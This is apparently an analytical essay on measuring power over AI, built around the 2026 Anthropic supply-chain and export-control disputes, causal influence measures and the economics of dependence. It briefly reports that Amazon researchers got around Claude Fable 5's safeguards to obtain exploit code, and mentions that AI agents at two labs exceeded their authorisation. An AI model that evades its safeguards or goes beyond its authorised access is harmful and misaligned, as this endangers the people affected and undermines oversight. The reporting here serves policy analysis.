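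On 3 March 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth determined that buying from Anthropic was a supply-chain risk to national security. He acted under section 4713 of title 41 of the US Code, according to the judges quoted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The government made a parallel designation under section 3252 of title 10. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says that with the two designations the government could bar contractors and their suppliers from using Anthropic's products.

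Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got different results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In the *Anthropic v. DOW summary judgment order* (2026), she doubted that officials really feared sabotage. A few days before the government acted, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the interest of national defence. Lin reasoned that this would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security rather than a threat to it. Immediately after the government acted, the Department was still trying to agree a contract with the company.

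The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority said the legal test depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The relevant conduct was building restrictions into the model, and the majority thought the Department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would add more. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the version at issue, after deployment, but the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

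The judges treated the power to train a model as control over everyone who later relies on it, even if the developer can't access their copy. This seems right for the two restrictions, because Anthropic had already imposed them, whether or not it could alter ClaudeGov later. The power to train is weaker evidence of future sabotage, because the Department could presumably test an update before installing it.

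Anthropic and the Department could each block the arrangement the other wanted, but neither could impose its own. Anthropic had the final say over its restrictions, since neither designation forced it to remove them. The Department had the final say over whether the military and its contractors could use Claude in the Department's work, although the ruling did not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.

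That may change, because Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

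The second dispute was about a model the public was already using. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could access either model. The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a section of the export regulations, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

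The US government's order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The government's power over American users therefore came from this gap in Anthropic's technology, since they would have kept access with a working nationality check. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

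The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said eight other models, some of them much weaker, could produce the same demonstration. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* accused the company of responding recklessly and being unwilling to address the government's concerns.

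A map of formal powers could easily omit Amazon's part in this. Amazon's non-voting shares and role as a cloud host gave it no say over Fable 5's safeguards, but its researchers had information that officials took seriously. How much this mattered is unclear. At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks.

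Kessler's testimony, reported by S&P Global (2026), also helps fill in the consent column. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but the bureau doesn't need their formal approval to send a company a letter of this kind. Four members of the House of Representatives had already asked Lutnick, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether his department had skipped a legally required review and public notice, and who in the administration would decide whether to restore access. An outside researcher should probably leave an entry blank when legislators themselves have to ask for the answer.

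The suspension ended through negotiation. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nineteen days after the order. According to 9to5Mac, Lutnick wrote in his letter that the government lifted the controls because Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future releases.

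Anthropic also trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to future models that surpass existing ones in areas relevant to national security.

The government ultimately decided whether Fable 5 was available, and Anthropic decided how to fix the weakness. Anthropic probably would have fixed it anyway, since it routinely fixes jailbreaks. It is much less likely that Anthropic would have withdrawn its newest product from every customer for nearly three weeks on its own.

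### Control that appears only in a crisis

*Latent control* is a power that an actor doesn't use in ordinary times but could use in a crisis. A researcher who scored governments on 11 June by how often they had used export controls to take a released frontier model offline would probably have given the United States zero, even though the legal authority that Lutnick used the next day already existed.

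A record of past behaviour understates latent control for a simple reason. The chance of seeing a power used in a given year is

P(use) = P(crisis) × P(use if there is a crisis)

and latent control is the second factor. Suppose that a serious crisis has a one in ten chance of occurring in any year, and that the government would certainly shut the system down if one did. The chance that five years pass without a single shutdown is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. The record would then most likely be blank, even though the government's control in a crisis was complete.

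A government can also have no compulsory orders on record because companies do what it asks. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that in late June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. OpenAI complied but said such oversight shouldn't become the long-term default. A presidential order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their models before release. Kessler told the July hearing that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the scheme. If they all follow it, a count of compulsory orders will stay low while the government's influence over releases grows.

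The table therefore needs two versions, one for ordinary times and one for an emergency. The entries for consent are the most likely to differ. A cloud host that must normally give a month's notice may be able to cut off a customer at once if it suspects an attack, and a minister may be able to act without a colleague's signature. The researcher should also record how long each power takes to work, because a right to inspect in sixty days is no use in a crisis that lasts a week.

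Latent powers are also easy to exaggerate. Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act but did not use it, so we can't tell from this episode whether a court would have let him force Anthropic to drop its restrictions. Lin's ruling shows that a judge can strike down a designation that officials thought they had the authority to make. A power can also fail because staff threaten to leave, as most of OpenAI's did after its board dismissed Sam Altman. Rehearsals can reduce some of this uncertainty. For example, a developer and its host could suspend a test version of a model, measure how long it takes and see who notices. But nobody can rehearse a court's response to an order that no government has yet given, so the map should mark such a power as untested.

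## Estimating what an actor's choice changes

A map of who can stop a system doesn't show how much would change if they did. The Commerce Department's letter took Fable 5 away from its users for nineteen days, but many of them could have done the same work with another model. To find out how much the letter mattered, a researcher has to estimate counterfactual influence numerically.

The simplest such number is Dahl's M, the probability that B does something if A acts minus the probability that B does it if A doesn't. Suppose a developer is deciding whether its assistant should remind users over 65 to get a flu vaccination. It turns the reminder on for 10,000 of them, picked at random, and leaves it off for another 10,000. By spring, 34 per cent of the first group and 31 per cent of the second have had the vaccine, so M is 0.03. If the assistant has two million users over 65, reminding them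 all would lead to about 60,000 extra vaccinations.

Chance differences between the groups make this figure uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for M runs from about 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, or 34,000 to 86,000 vaccinations. With only 500 people in each group, it would run from about −3 to 9 points, and the trial could not show whether the reminder had any effect.

Random assignment makes the two groups alike except for the reminder and chance differences. Most uses of power over AI happen once and affect everybody, so there is no second group to compare against.

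### Senators who followed the majority

Dahl, James March and their colleague Nasatir tried to estimate influence without an experiment. They ranked the 34 US senators who held office continuously from early 1946 to late 1954, once for foreign policy and once for tax and economic policy.

In principle, a senator's influence is the sum of two amounts: how much a bill's chance of passing rises if the senator works for it instead of doing nothing, and how much it falls if the senator works against it instead of doing nothing. The chance of passing if the senator does nothing cancels out of this sum, which leaves the chance with the senator's support minus the chance with the senator's opposition. This was convenient because a record of votes doesn't show who did nothing before the vote.

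The researchers used a variant that compared senators in pairs. Senator George would usually rank above Senator Knowland if bills that George favoured and Knowland opposed passed more often than bills that Knowland favoured and George opposed. Of the 561 possible pairs, they tabulated 158 for foreign policy and 206 for tax. Only three senators, including George, ranked high in both areas. Dahl thought the rankings roughly matched what people who knew the Senate would expect.

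Nobody had recorded what senators did before each vote, so the researchers treated the vote itself as evidence of earlier efforts. This led to what Dahl called the problem of the chameleon. A senator who never takes a position, but guesses which side will win and votes with it, would get the highest possible rank while influencing nobody. A satellite is a chameleon who copies one particular senator. If Senator Hoey had always copied George (Dahl had no evidence that he did), he would have ranked as high as George.

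The same mistake is easy to make with companies. Suppose a developer publicly supported ten AI bills, nine of which passed, and opposed ten others, one of which passed. Subtracting the second pass rate from the first (0.9 − 0.1) gives 0.8, which looks like enormous influence. But if the developer chose each position to match how its lobbyists expected the vote to go, its true influence could be zero.

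Dahl treated chameleon behaviour as doing nothing and used only the cases in which someone actually worked for or against a bill. Identifying those cases requires dated evidence, such as meeting records and early drafts. Dahl doubted that anyone could collect enough for the Senate, which is far more open than most companies. Even an early position doesn't prove influence, since the developer and the majority may both have thought the bill sensible.

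### When each of several actors would be enough

Some outcomes have several causes, each sufficient on its own. Suppose a police force wants face-recognition software, and three developers each sell it a system that would meet all its needs. If any one developer had refused, the force would still have had the other two systems, so M is zero for each developer, even though the force would have had no software if all three had refused.

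The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with this by counting how far each actor was from making a difference. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters could have reversed the result alone. If the candidate wins 11–0, nobody could. But if five supporters had switched, the vote would have stood at 6–5, and each remaining supporter would have been decisive. The definition is:

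degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on this actor. In the 6–5 vote, k is 0 and each supporter has a degree of 1. In the 11–0 vote, k is 5 and each supporter has a degree of 1/6. For each of the three developers, k is 2 because the other two would have to refuse first, so each has a degree of 1/3. An actor who was not a cause has a degree of 0.

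This measure avoids the conclusion that nobody was responsible, and it distinguishes a sole supplier from one of many. Chockler (2016) adds in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people divide responsibility.

The exact fractions are harder to defend because they depend on how the researcher describes the situation. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. If the description includes only who threw, Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit, her degree is 1, provided we allow that Billy could have thrown and missed. If we rule that out because Billy never misses, her degree is 1/2 again. The same difficulty would arise if two models each gave an attacker a working method and the attacker used whichever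 arrived first. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refinement that narrows the choice by considering which situations are normal, but someone still has to decide what is normal in an industry that changes every few months.

The count also gives every change the same weight. A rival that nearly refused the police contract counts the same as one that would never have refused. If one rival split into two companies that each sold the software, k would rise from 2 to 3 and the other developers' degrees would fall from 1/3 to 1/4, even though their own choices hadn't changed.

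Researchers often don't know what rivals would have done. Chockler and Halpern handle an actor's uncertainty by averaging its degree of responsibility over the situations it thought possible. They call this average *blame*, although it ignores intentions. Suppose one developer thought there was a 60 per cent chance that both rivals would sell to the police and a 40 per cent chance that neither would. Its degree of blame for the sale is 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.6, but the chance that its refusal would have left the police without software is 0.4. The second figure is more useful for measuring power because it is an estimate of what the developer's choice would change.

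### Why influences need not add up to one

Unlike market shares, influences don't have to add up to 100 per cent. The three developers' influences on the police force added up to zero. If a hospital's AI system needs a particular chip supplier, cloud host and developer, and any one of them could halt it, each has an influence of 1 and the total is 3. Degrees of responsibility don't add up to 1 either. They total 6 in the 6–5 vote and about 1.8 in the 11–0 vote.

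Dividing each company's influence by the total can make a company look weaker, and power less concentrated, when the company's own influence hasn't changed. The hospital's three suppliers would each get a third, for an HHI of 3,333. If the hospital then hired a security contractor that could also halt the system, each share would fall to a quarter and the HHI to 2,500. But the chip supplier could still halt the system alone, and there would be one more company able to halt it.

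Indices of pivotal voters add up to one because they are designed to divide a fixed total. They are useful for comparing positions under a voting rule, but they can't measure how much each voter's choice changes the outcome. It is safer to report each actor's influence separately, and then the joint influence of any group that might act together.

### When a rival would step in

If a frontier developer withholds a model, another developer will usually soon release one that is as good. The decision then delays access to that level of capability, and the length of the delay is a measure of the developer's influence.

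Epoch AI's records give a rough idea of how long that would be. Its Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026, which held the top score for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as having "changed hands 17 times" in that period.

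That wording suggests more turnover among developers than there was, because OpenAI's new models often overtook its own earlier ones. Going by Epoch AI's later table, which lists every model's developer and release date, the lead passed between developers only nine times. OpenAI held it for 216 days in 2025 with a succession of models.

To estimate the effect of withholding one model, we need the time until a different developer matched its score. These are some examples calculated from the later table:

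| Leading model | Release date | First model from another developer to match it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 17 December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 104 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 126 days |
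| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 47 days |

The median delay for the 16 leading models from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.5 Pro was about 90 days, nearly twice the headline figure of seven weeks. Delays ranged from 16 to 216 days.

Small errors in the scores can change these delays a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 came within a tenth of a point of GPT-5.2 Pro's score after 56 days, and treating that as a match would cut the delay by more than half. Claude Fable 5 overtook GPT-5.5 Pro in only one of Epoch AI's two editions.

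The calculation also assumes that rivals would have released the same models on the same days. They might have been slower without a competitor to chase or copy. OpenAI's o1 was among the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and other companies might have taken longer to build theirs if OpenAI had kept o1 secret. But a rival with a finished, unreleased model could have released it at once. So three months is a reasonable first guess for a typical model, but it could be far off for any particular one.

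Developers acting together could cause a longer delay. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. If all American developers withheld their models, the delay might therefore be more than twice as long as if only one did. This again assumes that Chinese developers don't depend on American models for their own progress.

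A delay of a few months can still matter. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities without human help. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record from before Mythos. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of Mythos from that of other models or of more people looking. If a rival's model would have set off the same surge three months later, Anthropic's decision to build Mythos mainly brought the disclosures forward. That could be very valuable if it let defenders fix the vulnerabilities before attackers found them.

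### Decisions that no rival would copy

Anthropic also chose who could use Mythos first, and it let selected partners find and fix bugs before the public release. A rival might have built an equally capable model and released it to everyone at once. When a rival would have built the same capability anyway, a developer has little influence over whether it exists, but can still greatly influence how people first encounter it.

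Default settings are the clearest example. Suppose an assistant has 300 million weekly users, and 2 per cent of them, or six million people, ask about a proposed housing law before a referendum. By default, the assistant gives the arguments against the law first, which lowers support among those people by one percentage point. If they all vote, the law loses 60,000 votes because of the default. No other company can change that default for those users, and it keeps affecting answers to new questions, whereas a lead in capability fades after 90 days.

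A default can also matter without pushing everyone in one direction. Riker's *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* compares Dahl's measure with one from James March, who saw influence as the ability to restrict the range of outcomes. An assistant that names only three of ten candidates makes the other seven less likely to win, even if it doesn't favour any of the three it names.

Users can switch to another assistant, but switching protects them less if competing assistants behave alike. For example, AI systems tend to cite the same news outlets.

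### What the pauses of 2026 reveal

Developers sometimes voluntarily limit their own work, which seems to offer a chance to observe their influence directly. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Later that month Anthropic said it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

These pauses are good evidence of operational control, because they show that each company could stop some of its own training. They are much weaker evidence of influence over the frontier. The top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so even a complete two-week standstill would leave the score only about half a point below trend. The 90 per cent interval for Claude Fable 5's score is more than six points wide, so nobody could detect the pause from the index alone.

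Comparing the company's progress before and after the pause would be misleading too. The pauses came in a summer when AI agents at both companies had exceeded their authorisation, and investigating those incidents might have slowed the work anyway. A better comparison would start with the release dates each company had planned before the pause and use developers that did not pause to estimate how much schedules were slipping generally. If the paused developer released its next model six weeks late and the others were four weeks late, the pause might account for two weeks of the delay.

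Subtracting rivals' delay from the paused developer's could still give the wrong estimate, because rivals may react to the pause. If they slowed down because of it, the subtraction would remove part of the pause's effect. If they sped up to take advantage of it, the subtraction would exaggerate how much the pause delayed the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused at around the same time, so neither is a clean comparison for the other. Outsiders would need the companies' internal schedules and some evidence of why rivals changed theirs.

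### Experiments on persuasion

Researchers can run experiments on how AI affects individual people. The largest comparison with expert human persuaders is Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. A computer randomly assigned each person to an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, an AI that chatted about something non-political. People did not know which kind of persuader they had.

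The AI persuaders were models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, with instructions to persuade by providing information. They raised agreement by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. The human persuaders had cash prizes to compete for, and the experts also had time to prepare, but none of the groups did as well:

| Human persuaders | Effect compared with control | AI's lead over them |
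|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters included four world champions, and they had voted on which policies everyone would argue about. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

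The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

Most of the effect on attitudes had faded by the time Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too low to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared. The participants were paid volunteers who talked to strangers for a median of 14 minutes, and few voters would give a political chatbot that much attention. The results may not extend to spoken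 conversations or to people who already know each other.

Because the experiment assigned people at random, it is strong evidence that *exposure* to a persuasive AI changes minds. It doesn't measure the influence of the company that owns the AI, because it compares talking to an AI persuader with having no persuasive conversation, and a developer's decision rarely determines which of these a person gets. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, the effect on society depends on what AI persuasion displaces.

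Suppose a political campaign plans to use a developer's model for text conversations with voters, and the developer forbids it. The campaign holds 70 per cent of the conversations with a rival's equally persuasive model and 20 per cent with human persuaders, and it drops the other 10 per cent. Using the effects among people who answered the follow-up, the ban reduces the average change in attitude by:

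(0.7 × 0) + (0.2 × 5.6) + (0.1 × 12.9) = 2.4 points

The 5.6 figure is the AI's immediate lead over human persuaders. The developer's decision therefore changes attitudes by 2.4 points, less than a fifth of the 12.9 points estimated from exposure alone. The same calculation gives an effect of about half a point several months later.

One part of the study comes closer to measuring an owner's choice. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The limited AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 without the limits. A developer could impose similar limits on its own assistant, although users could switch to another one.

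The developer's choice may also matter a great deal for accuracy. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people whose partner made more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think the partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). If users can't detect errors, they have little reason to leave an assistant that makes them, so competition may not correct the developer's decision.

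Suppliers could also have influence when rival campaigns have equal access to the best models. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a developer could tilt the contest by deciding which positions its model will argue for. If the model helped one side but refused to help the other, the refused side would need a substitute, and the effect would depend on how good the substitute was.

An experiment to measure the owner's influence would have to randomise the owner's policy and leave people free to respond. For example, a developer could let its assistant argue about a law in some towns but not in others, and survey residents of both several weeks later, including people who had switched to a competitor or never used the assistant. The difference in opinion between the two groups of towns would reflect whatever people used instead of the assistant, as well as their conversations with it. Developers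 are in the best position to run such trials, but they may not want to publish the results. Outsiders may have to wait for a developer to introduce a policy in some places before others, and check that the developer didn't choose those places because opinion there was already changing.

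## Estimating what others could do without a supplier or system

A developer that forbids using its AI system for political persuasion changes little if campaigns can switch to an equally persuasive rival system. Because customers' alternatives limit a supplier's influence, a researcher can also study its power by estimating what customers would lose if it withdrew.

### Power as the other side's dependence

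The American sociologist Richard Emerson turned this idea into a theory in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He held that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B depends more on A the more it wants what A provides, and less if it can easily get the same thing elsewhere. A newspaper hardly depends on the developer of its transcription program if a dozen other programs work just as well, or if it records only two interviews a year.

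Emerson listed four ways for the weaker side to reduce an imbalance. The surgery with the AI assistant could rely less on the developer by sending only the longest messages through the assistant. It could test a second product. It could join other surgeries and negotiate as a group, or give the developer a reason to value the relationship, such as a public endorsement. Any of these would weaken the developer's position without changing who owns chips, models or shares.

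Two organizations can also depend on each other. A developer and its only cloud host, for example, might each be able to ruin the other by ending their contract. If the losses were equal, subtracting one from the other would give zero even though each has great power over the other, so a researcher should report both losses.

The economist Albert Hirschman had applied similar reasoning to countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which he wrote to explain how Nazi Germany had used trade to put pressure on its neighbours. He argued that a country gains power over a trading partner when it can interrupt trade that the partner would struggle to replace. The same book introduced the index that became the HHI, as Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger recount in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (2025). Hirschman designed it to measure how heavily a country's trade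 relied on a few partners, and economists later made it a standard measure of competition between companies.

Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, point out that Hirschman's theory was about substitution, but that he and nearly everyone after him measured dependence by the size of trade flows. The size of the flow doesn't show whether a country that buys half its coal from one neighbour would need a week or several years to replace it.

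An alternative can lower a supplier's fee even if nobody uses it. Suppose the surgery's assistant saves it £60,000 a year before the developer's fee, and a keyword filter would save it £20,000 after all costs. The surgery will then pay at most £40,000 for the assistant. If serving the surgery costs the developer £10,000, the two have £30,000 to divide, and an equal split gives a fee of £25,000. If a better filter would save the surgery £40,000 after all costs, the surgery will pay at most £20,000 for the assistant, and an equal split gives a fee of £15,000, which is £10,000 a year less than before.

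The equal split is only one theory of bargaining. In another, the surgery's alternative affects the fee only if the surgery would do better by leaving than by taking the deal it would get anyway. The two sides would divide the full £50,000 that the assistant creates, which gives a fee of £35,000 with the old filter and £20,000 with the new one. The most the surgery would pay is the same under both theories, so that maximum is the safer figure to report.

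A supplier can also demand things other than money. During the Suez crisis, the United States threatened to withhold support for the pound, and Britain agreed to pull its troops back from the canal. According to Clayton and colleagues, a target complies with any such demand only if complying leaves it no worse off than refusing. No one can therefore extract more with a threat than the loss they can impose. Carrying out a threat usually hurts the threatener too, so the target may doubt that the threatener will follow through. A government that threatens many countries may accept the damage anyway, to make its next threat more believable.

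### Calculating the loss from a cut-off

To estimate the loss, a researcher needs to know how easily buyers can replace one supplier's product with another's. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures this. If σ is 3 and one supplier's price rises by 1 per cent while the others' prices stay the same, buyers cut their purchases from it by about 3 per cent relative to their purchases from the others.

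Economists often assume that σ is the same for every pair of suppliers and at every price. The cost of a given amount of useful output is then:

P = (a₁p₁^(1−σ) + a₂p₂^(1−σ) + … + aₙpₙ^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ))

Here p₁ is the first supplier's price, a₁ is a weight for how useful its product is to the buyer, and n is the number of suppliers. Each term inside the outer brackets, divided by the sum of them all, equals that supplier's share of the buyer's spending. Removing a supplier with share s therefore leaves a fraction 1 − s of the sum. Raising that fraction to the power 1/(1−σ) gives the *cut-off loss*:

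new P ÷ old P = (1 − s)^(−1/(σ−1))

The formula works only if σ is above 1. These are some of its results:

| Supplier's share of spending | σ = 3 | σ = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 1.41 | 1.07 |
| 90% | 3.16 | 1.26 |
| 99% | 10.00 | 1.58 |

A result of 1.41 means that the buyer is as badly off as if every price had risen by 41 per cent, so a fixed budget buys 29 per cent less. A supplier with 90 per cent of spending can do less damage than one with 50 per cent if its product is much easier to replace. In that case, the result might be 1.26 for the larger supplier and 1.41 for the smaller one. An HHI would rank the larger supplier higher, because its share contributes 8,100 points and the smaller supplier's contributes 2,500.

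The loss also grows faster as the share approaches 100 per cent. With σ = 3, cutting a supplier's share from 95 to 85 per cent reduces the result from 4.47 to 2.58, while cutting it from 15 to 5 per cent reduces it only from 1.08 to 1.03. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger conclude in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* that countries could gain much of the security they want by finding other sources for the few inputs that a great power almost completely controls, without cutting back trade in general.

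The same economists use this logic to measure *geoeconomic power*, a government's ability to influence foreign governments and firms through economic ties. They add up the shares of everything a government can cut off, which may include goods from foreign companies that it can pressure into joining. If that total share is Ω, the target's loss is:

β × 1/(σ − 1) × ln(1/(1 − Ω))

This is the natural logarithm of the cut-off loss, multiplied by β, a number between 0 and 1 that is lower when extra inputs add less and less output. With β = 0.8, σ = 3 and Ω = 0.5, the formula gives 0.28, or about 24 per cent less output.

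Adding the shares matters because joint threats are worse than separate ones. If two suppliers each had a 45 per cent share, losing one would raise the index by 35 per cent, but losing both would raise it by 216 per cent. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, traces a dominant country's power to its ability to coordinate such threats. It estimates that American power rests on financial services and Chinese power on manufacturing. These estimates are not specific to AI, but the calculation would also apply to a government that can direct both a chip designer and several cloud hosts.

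Estimating σ is harder than looking up a share. *Sector-Specific Substitution and the Effect of Sectoral Shocks* (2025) estimates it for industries from how firms' spending shares change when relative prices change. With σ = 3, if a product's relative price rises by 10 per cent, spending on it should fall by about 17 per cent relative to spending on the others. In AI, prices often fall just as a better model comes out, so it's hard to tell which change attracted customers. An estimate from small price changes may also be a poor guide to what happens when a product disappears.

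The formula optimistically assumes that rivals can expand enough to serve everyone who wants to switch and that they won't raise their prices. If a cloud host with half the market shut down, the remaining hosts could not double their machines overnight. Some customers would pay much more, and others would get no service.

### Cheap inputs that nobody can replace

The formula also estimates an input's importance from what buyers spend on it, but some essential inputs cost almost nothing. Akimitsu separates two ways a supplier can cause harm. In the *price channel*, a 1 per cent rise in an input's price raises the product's cost by 1 per cent times the input's share of that cost. The other is *lost supply*, when the manufacturer cannot get the input at any price.

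Gallium is the clearest case. If it made up 0.01 per cent of a chip's cost (an invented figure, though the true share is negligible), a tenfold rise in its price would add only 0.09 per cent to that cost. With the same share and σ = 3, the cut-off formula gives a loss of 0.005 per cent. Yet a factory without gallium cannot make the parts that require it, however much silicon and copper it buys. The error comes from setting σ above 1, which assumes that more of the other inputs can make up for the missing one.

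A better method is to estimate first how much of the lost gallium other suppliers could replace, and by when, and then how much production each missing kilogram would stop. China makes about 99 per cent of the world's gallium, so other suppliers could replace almost none of it at first. They could replace more in the long run. Gallium is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material for aluminium, and Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. To recover it, they would need extra equipment but no new mines. Akimitsu cites an assessment that existing sources could supply five times current production.

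If a factory had four months of gallium in stock and the new equipment took two years to install, it would lose 20 months of production. That estimate is more useful than either 0.005 per cent or "total dependence". The two years may be optimistic, because producers in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped making gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. A new plant could close for the same reason unless someone guaranteed to buy its output.

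Buyers may also take longer to switch materials than experts expect. Analysts long thought that manufacturers would replace copper with aluminium once copper cost three times as much. Copper has cost more than three and a half times as much for most of the past five years, but manufacturers have not made that switch. Instead, buyers use less of the expensive material. Akimitsu cites a US Department of Energy estimate that makers of some magnets would use about 43 per cent less heavy rare-earth metal per magnet if the metal's price doubled. Using less helps a great deal if half the supply disappears, but not if all of it does.

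Bhattathiripad and Veetil build some of these limits into a model of world trade. The model covers 80 economies with 50 industries each, and they cut trade between one pair of economies at a time, for all 3,160 pairs. Buyers who lose a supplier look for the same input from their other suppliers, in proportion to what they already bought from each. Prices stay fixed, as in the formula, but no supplier can sell more than it did before. Different industries' products are complements, so extra steel cannot make up for missing coal.

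In the median pair, one country loses more than four times as large a share of its economic activity as the other. Canada and Mexico would each lose about 10 per cent from a break with the United States, which would lose about 1 per cent or less from either break. The United States is the stronger party in all 79 of its relationships, and China is in all but one of its own.

Bhattathiripad and Veetil define power as the gap between the two losses and find that economic size explains much of it, mostly because the same dollar loss is a smaller fraction of a larger economy. Their model is reasonable for a general trade dispute but suits AI less well, because its fifty broad industries hardly separate EUV lithography machines from other equipment, or gallium from other metals. A small country that makes one irreplaceable machine would probably look weaker in this model than it is.

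### What AI users could switch to

Open-weight models offer good protection against a developer that withdraws its service, because nobody can recall a copy a customer has already downloaded. How much they help depends on how far they trail the best closed models. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they were about three months behind on average. Many of the strongest come from China, whose models as a whole have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months. A doctor's surgery that uses a model to sort messages might not notice a seven-month lag, but a bank trying to find its software vulnerabilities before an attacker does might find it disastrous.

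The customer also needs machines to run the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte of memory. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so the parameters alone need 13 chips, and users' conversations take up more memory. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces the 13 chips to seven, usually with some loss of quality. Most surgeries would rent this hardware from a cloud host.

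An open-weight model therefore gives a customer an outside option if a developer cuts it off, but often not if a host does. If the surgery's cloud company cuts it off, the surgery needs another company with spare chips, whichever model it uses. If a government blocks the country's access to chips, the weights may be of little use. Developers may also stop publishing weights. Customers could keep the last version they downloaded, but it would fall further behind with every new closed model.

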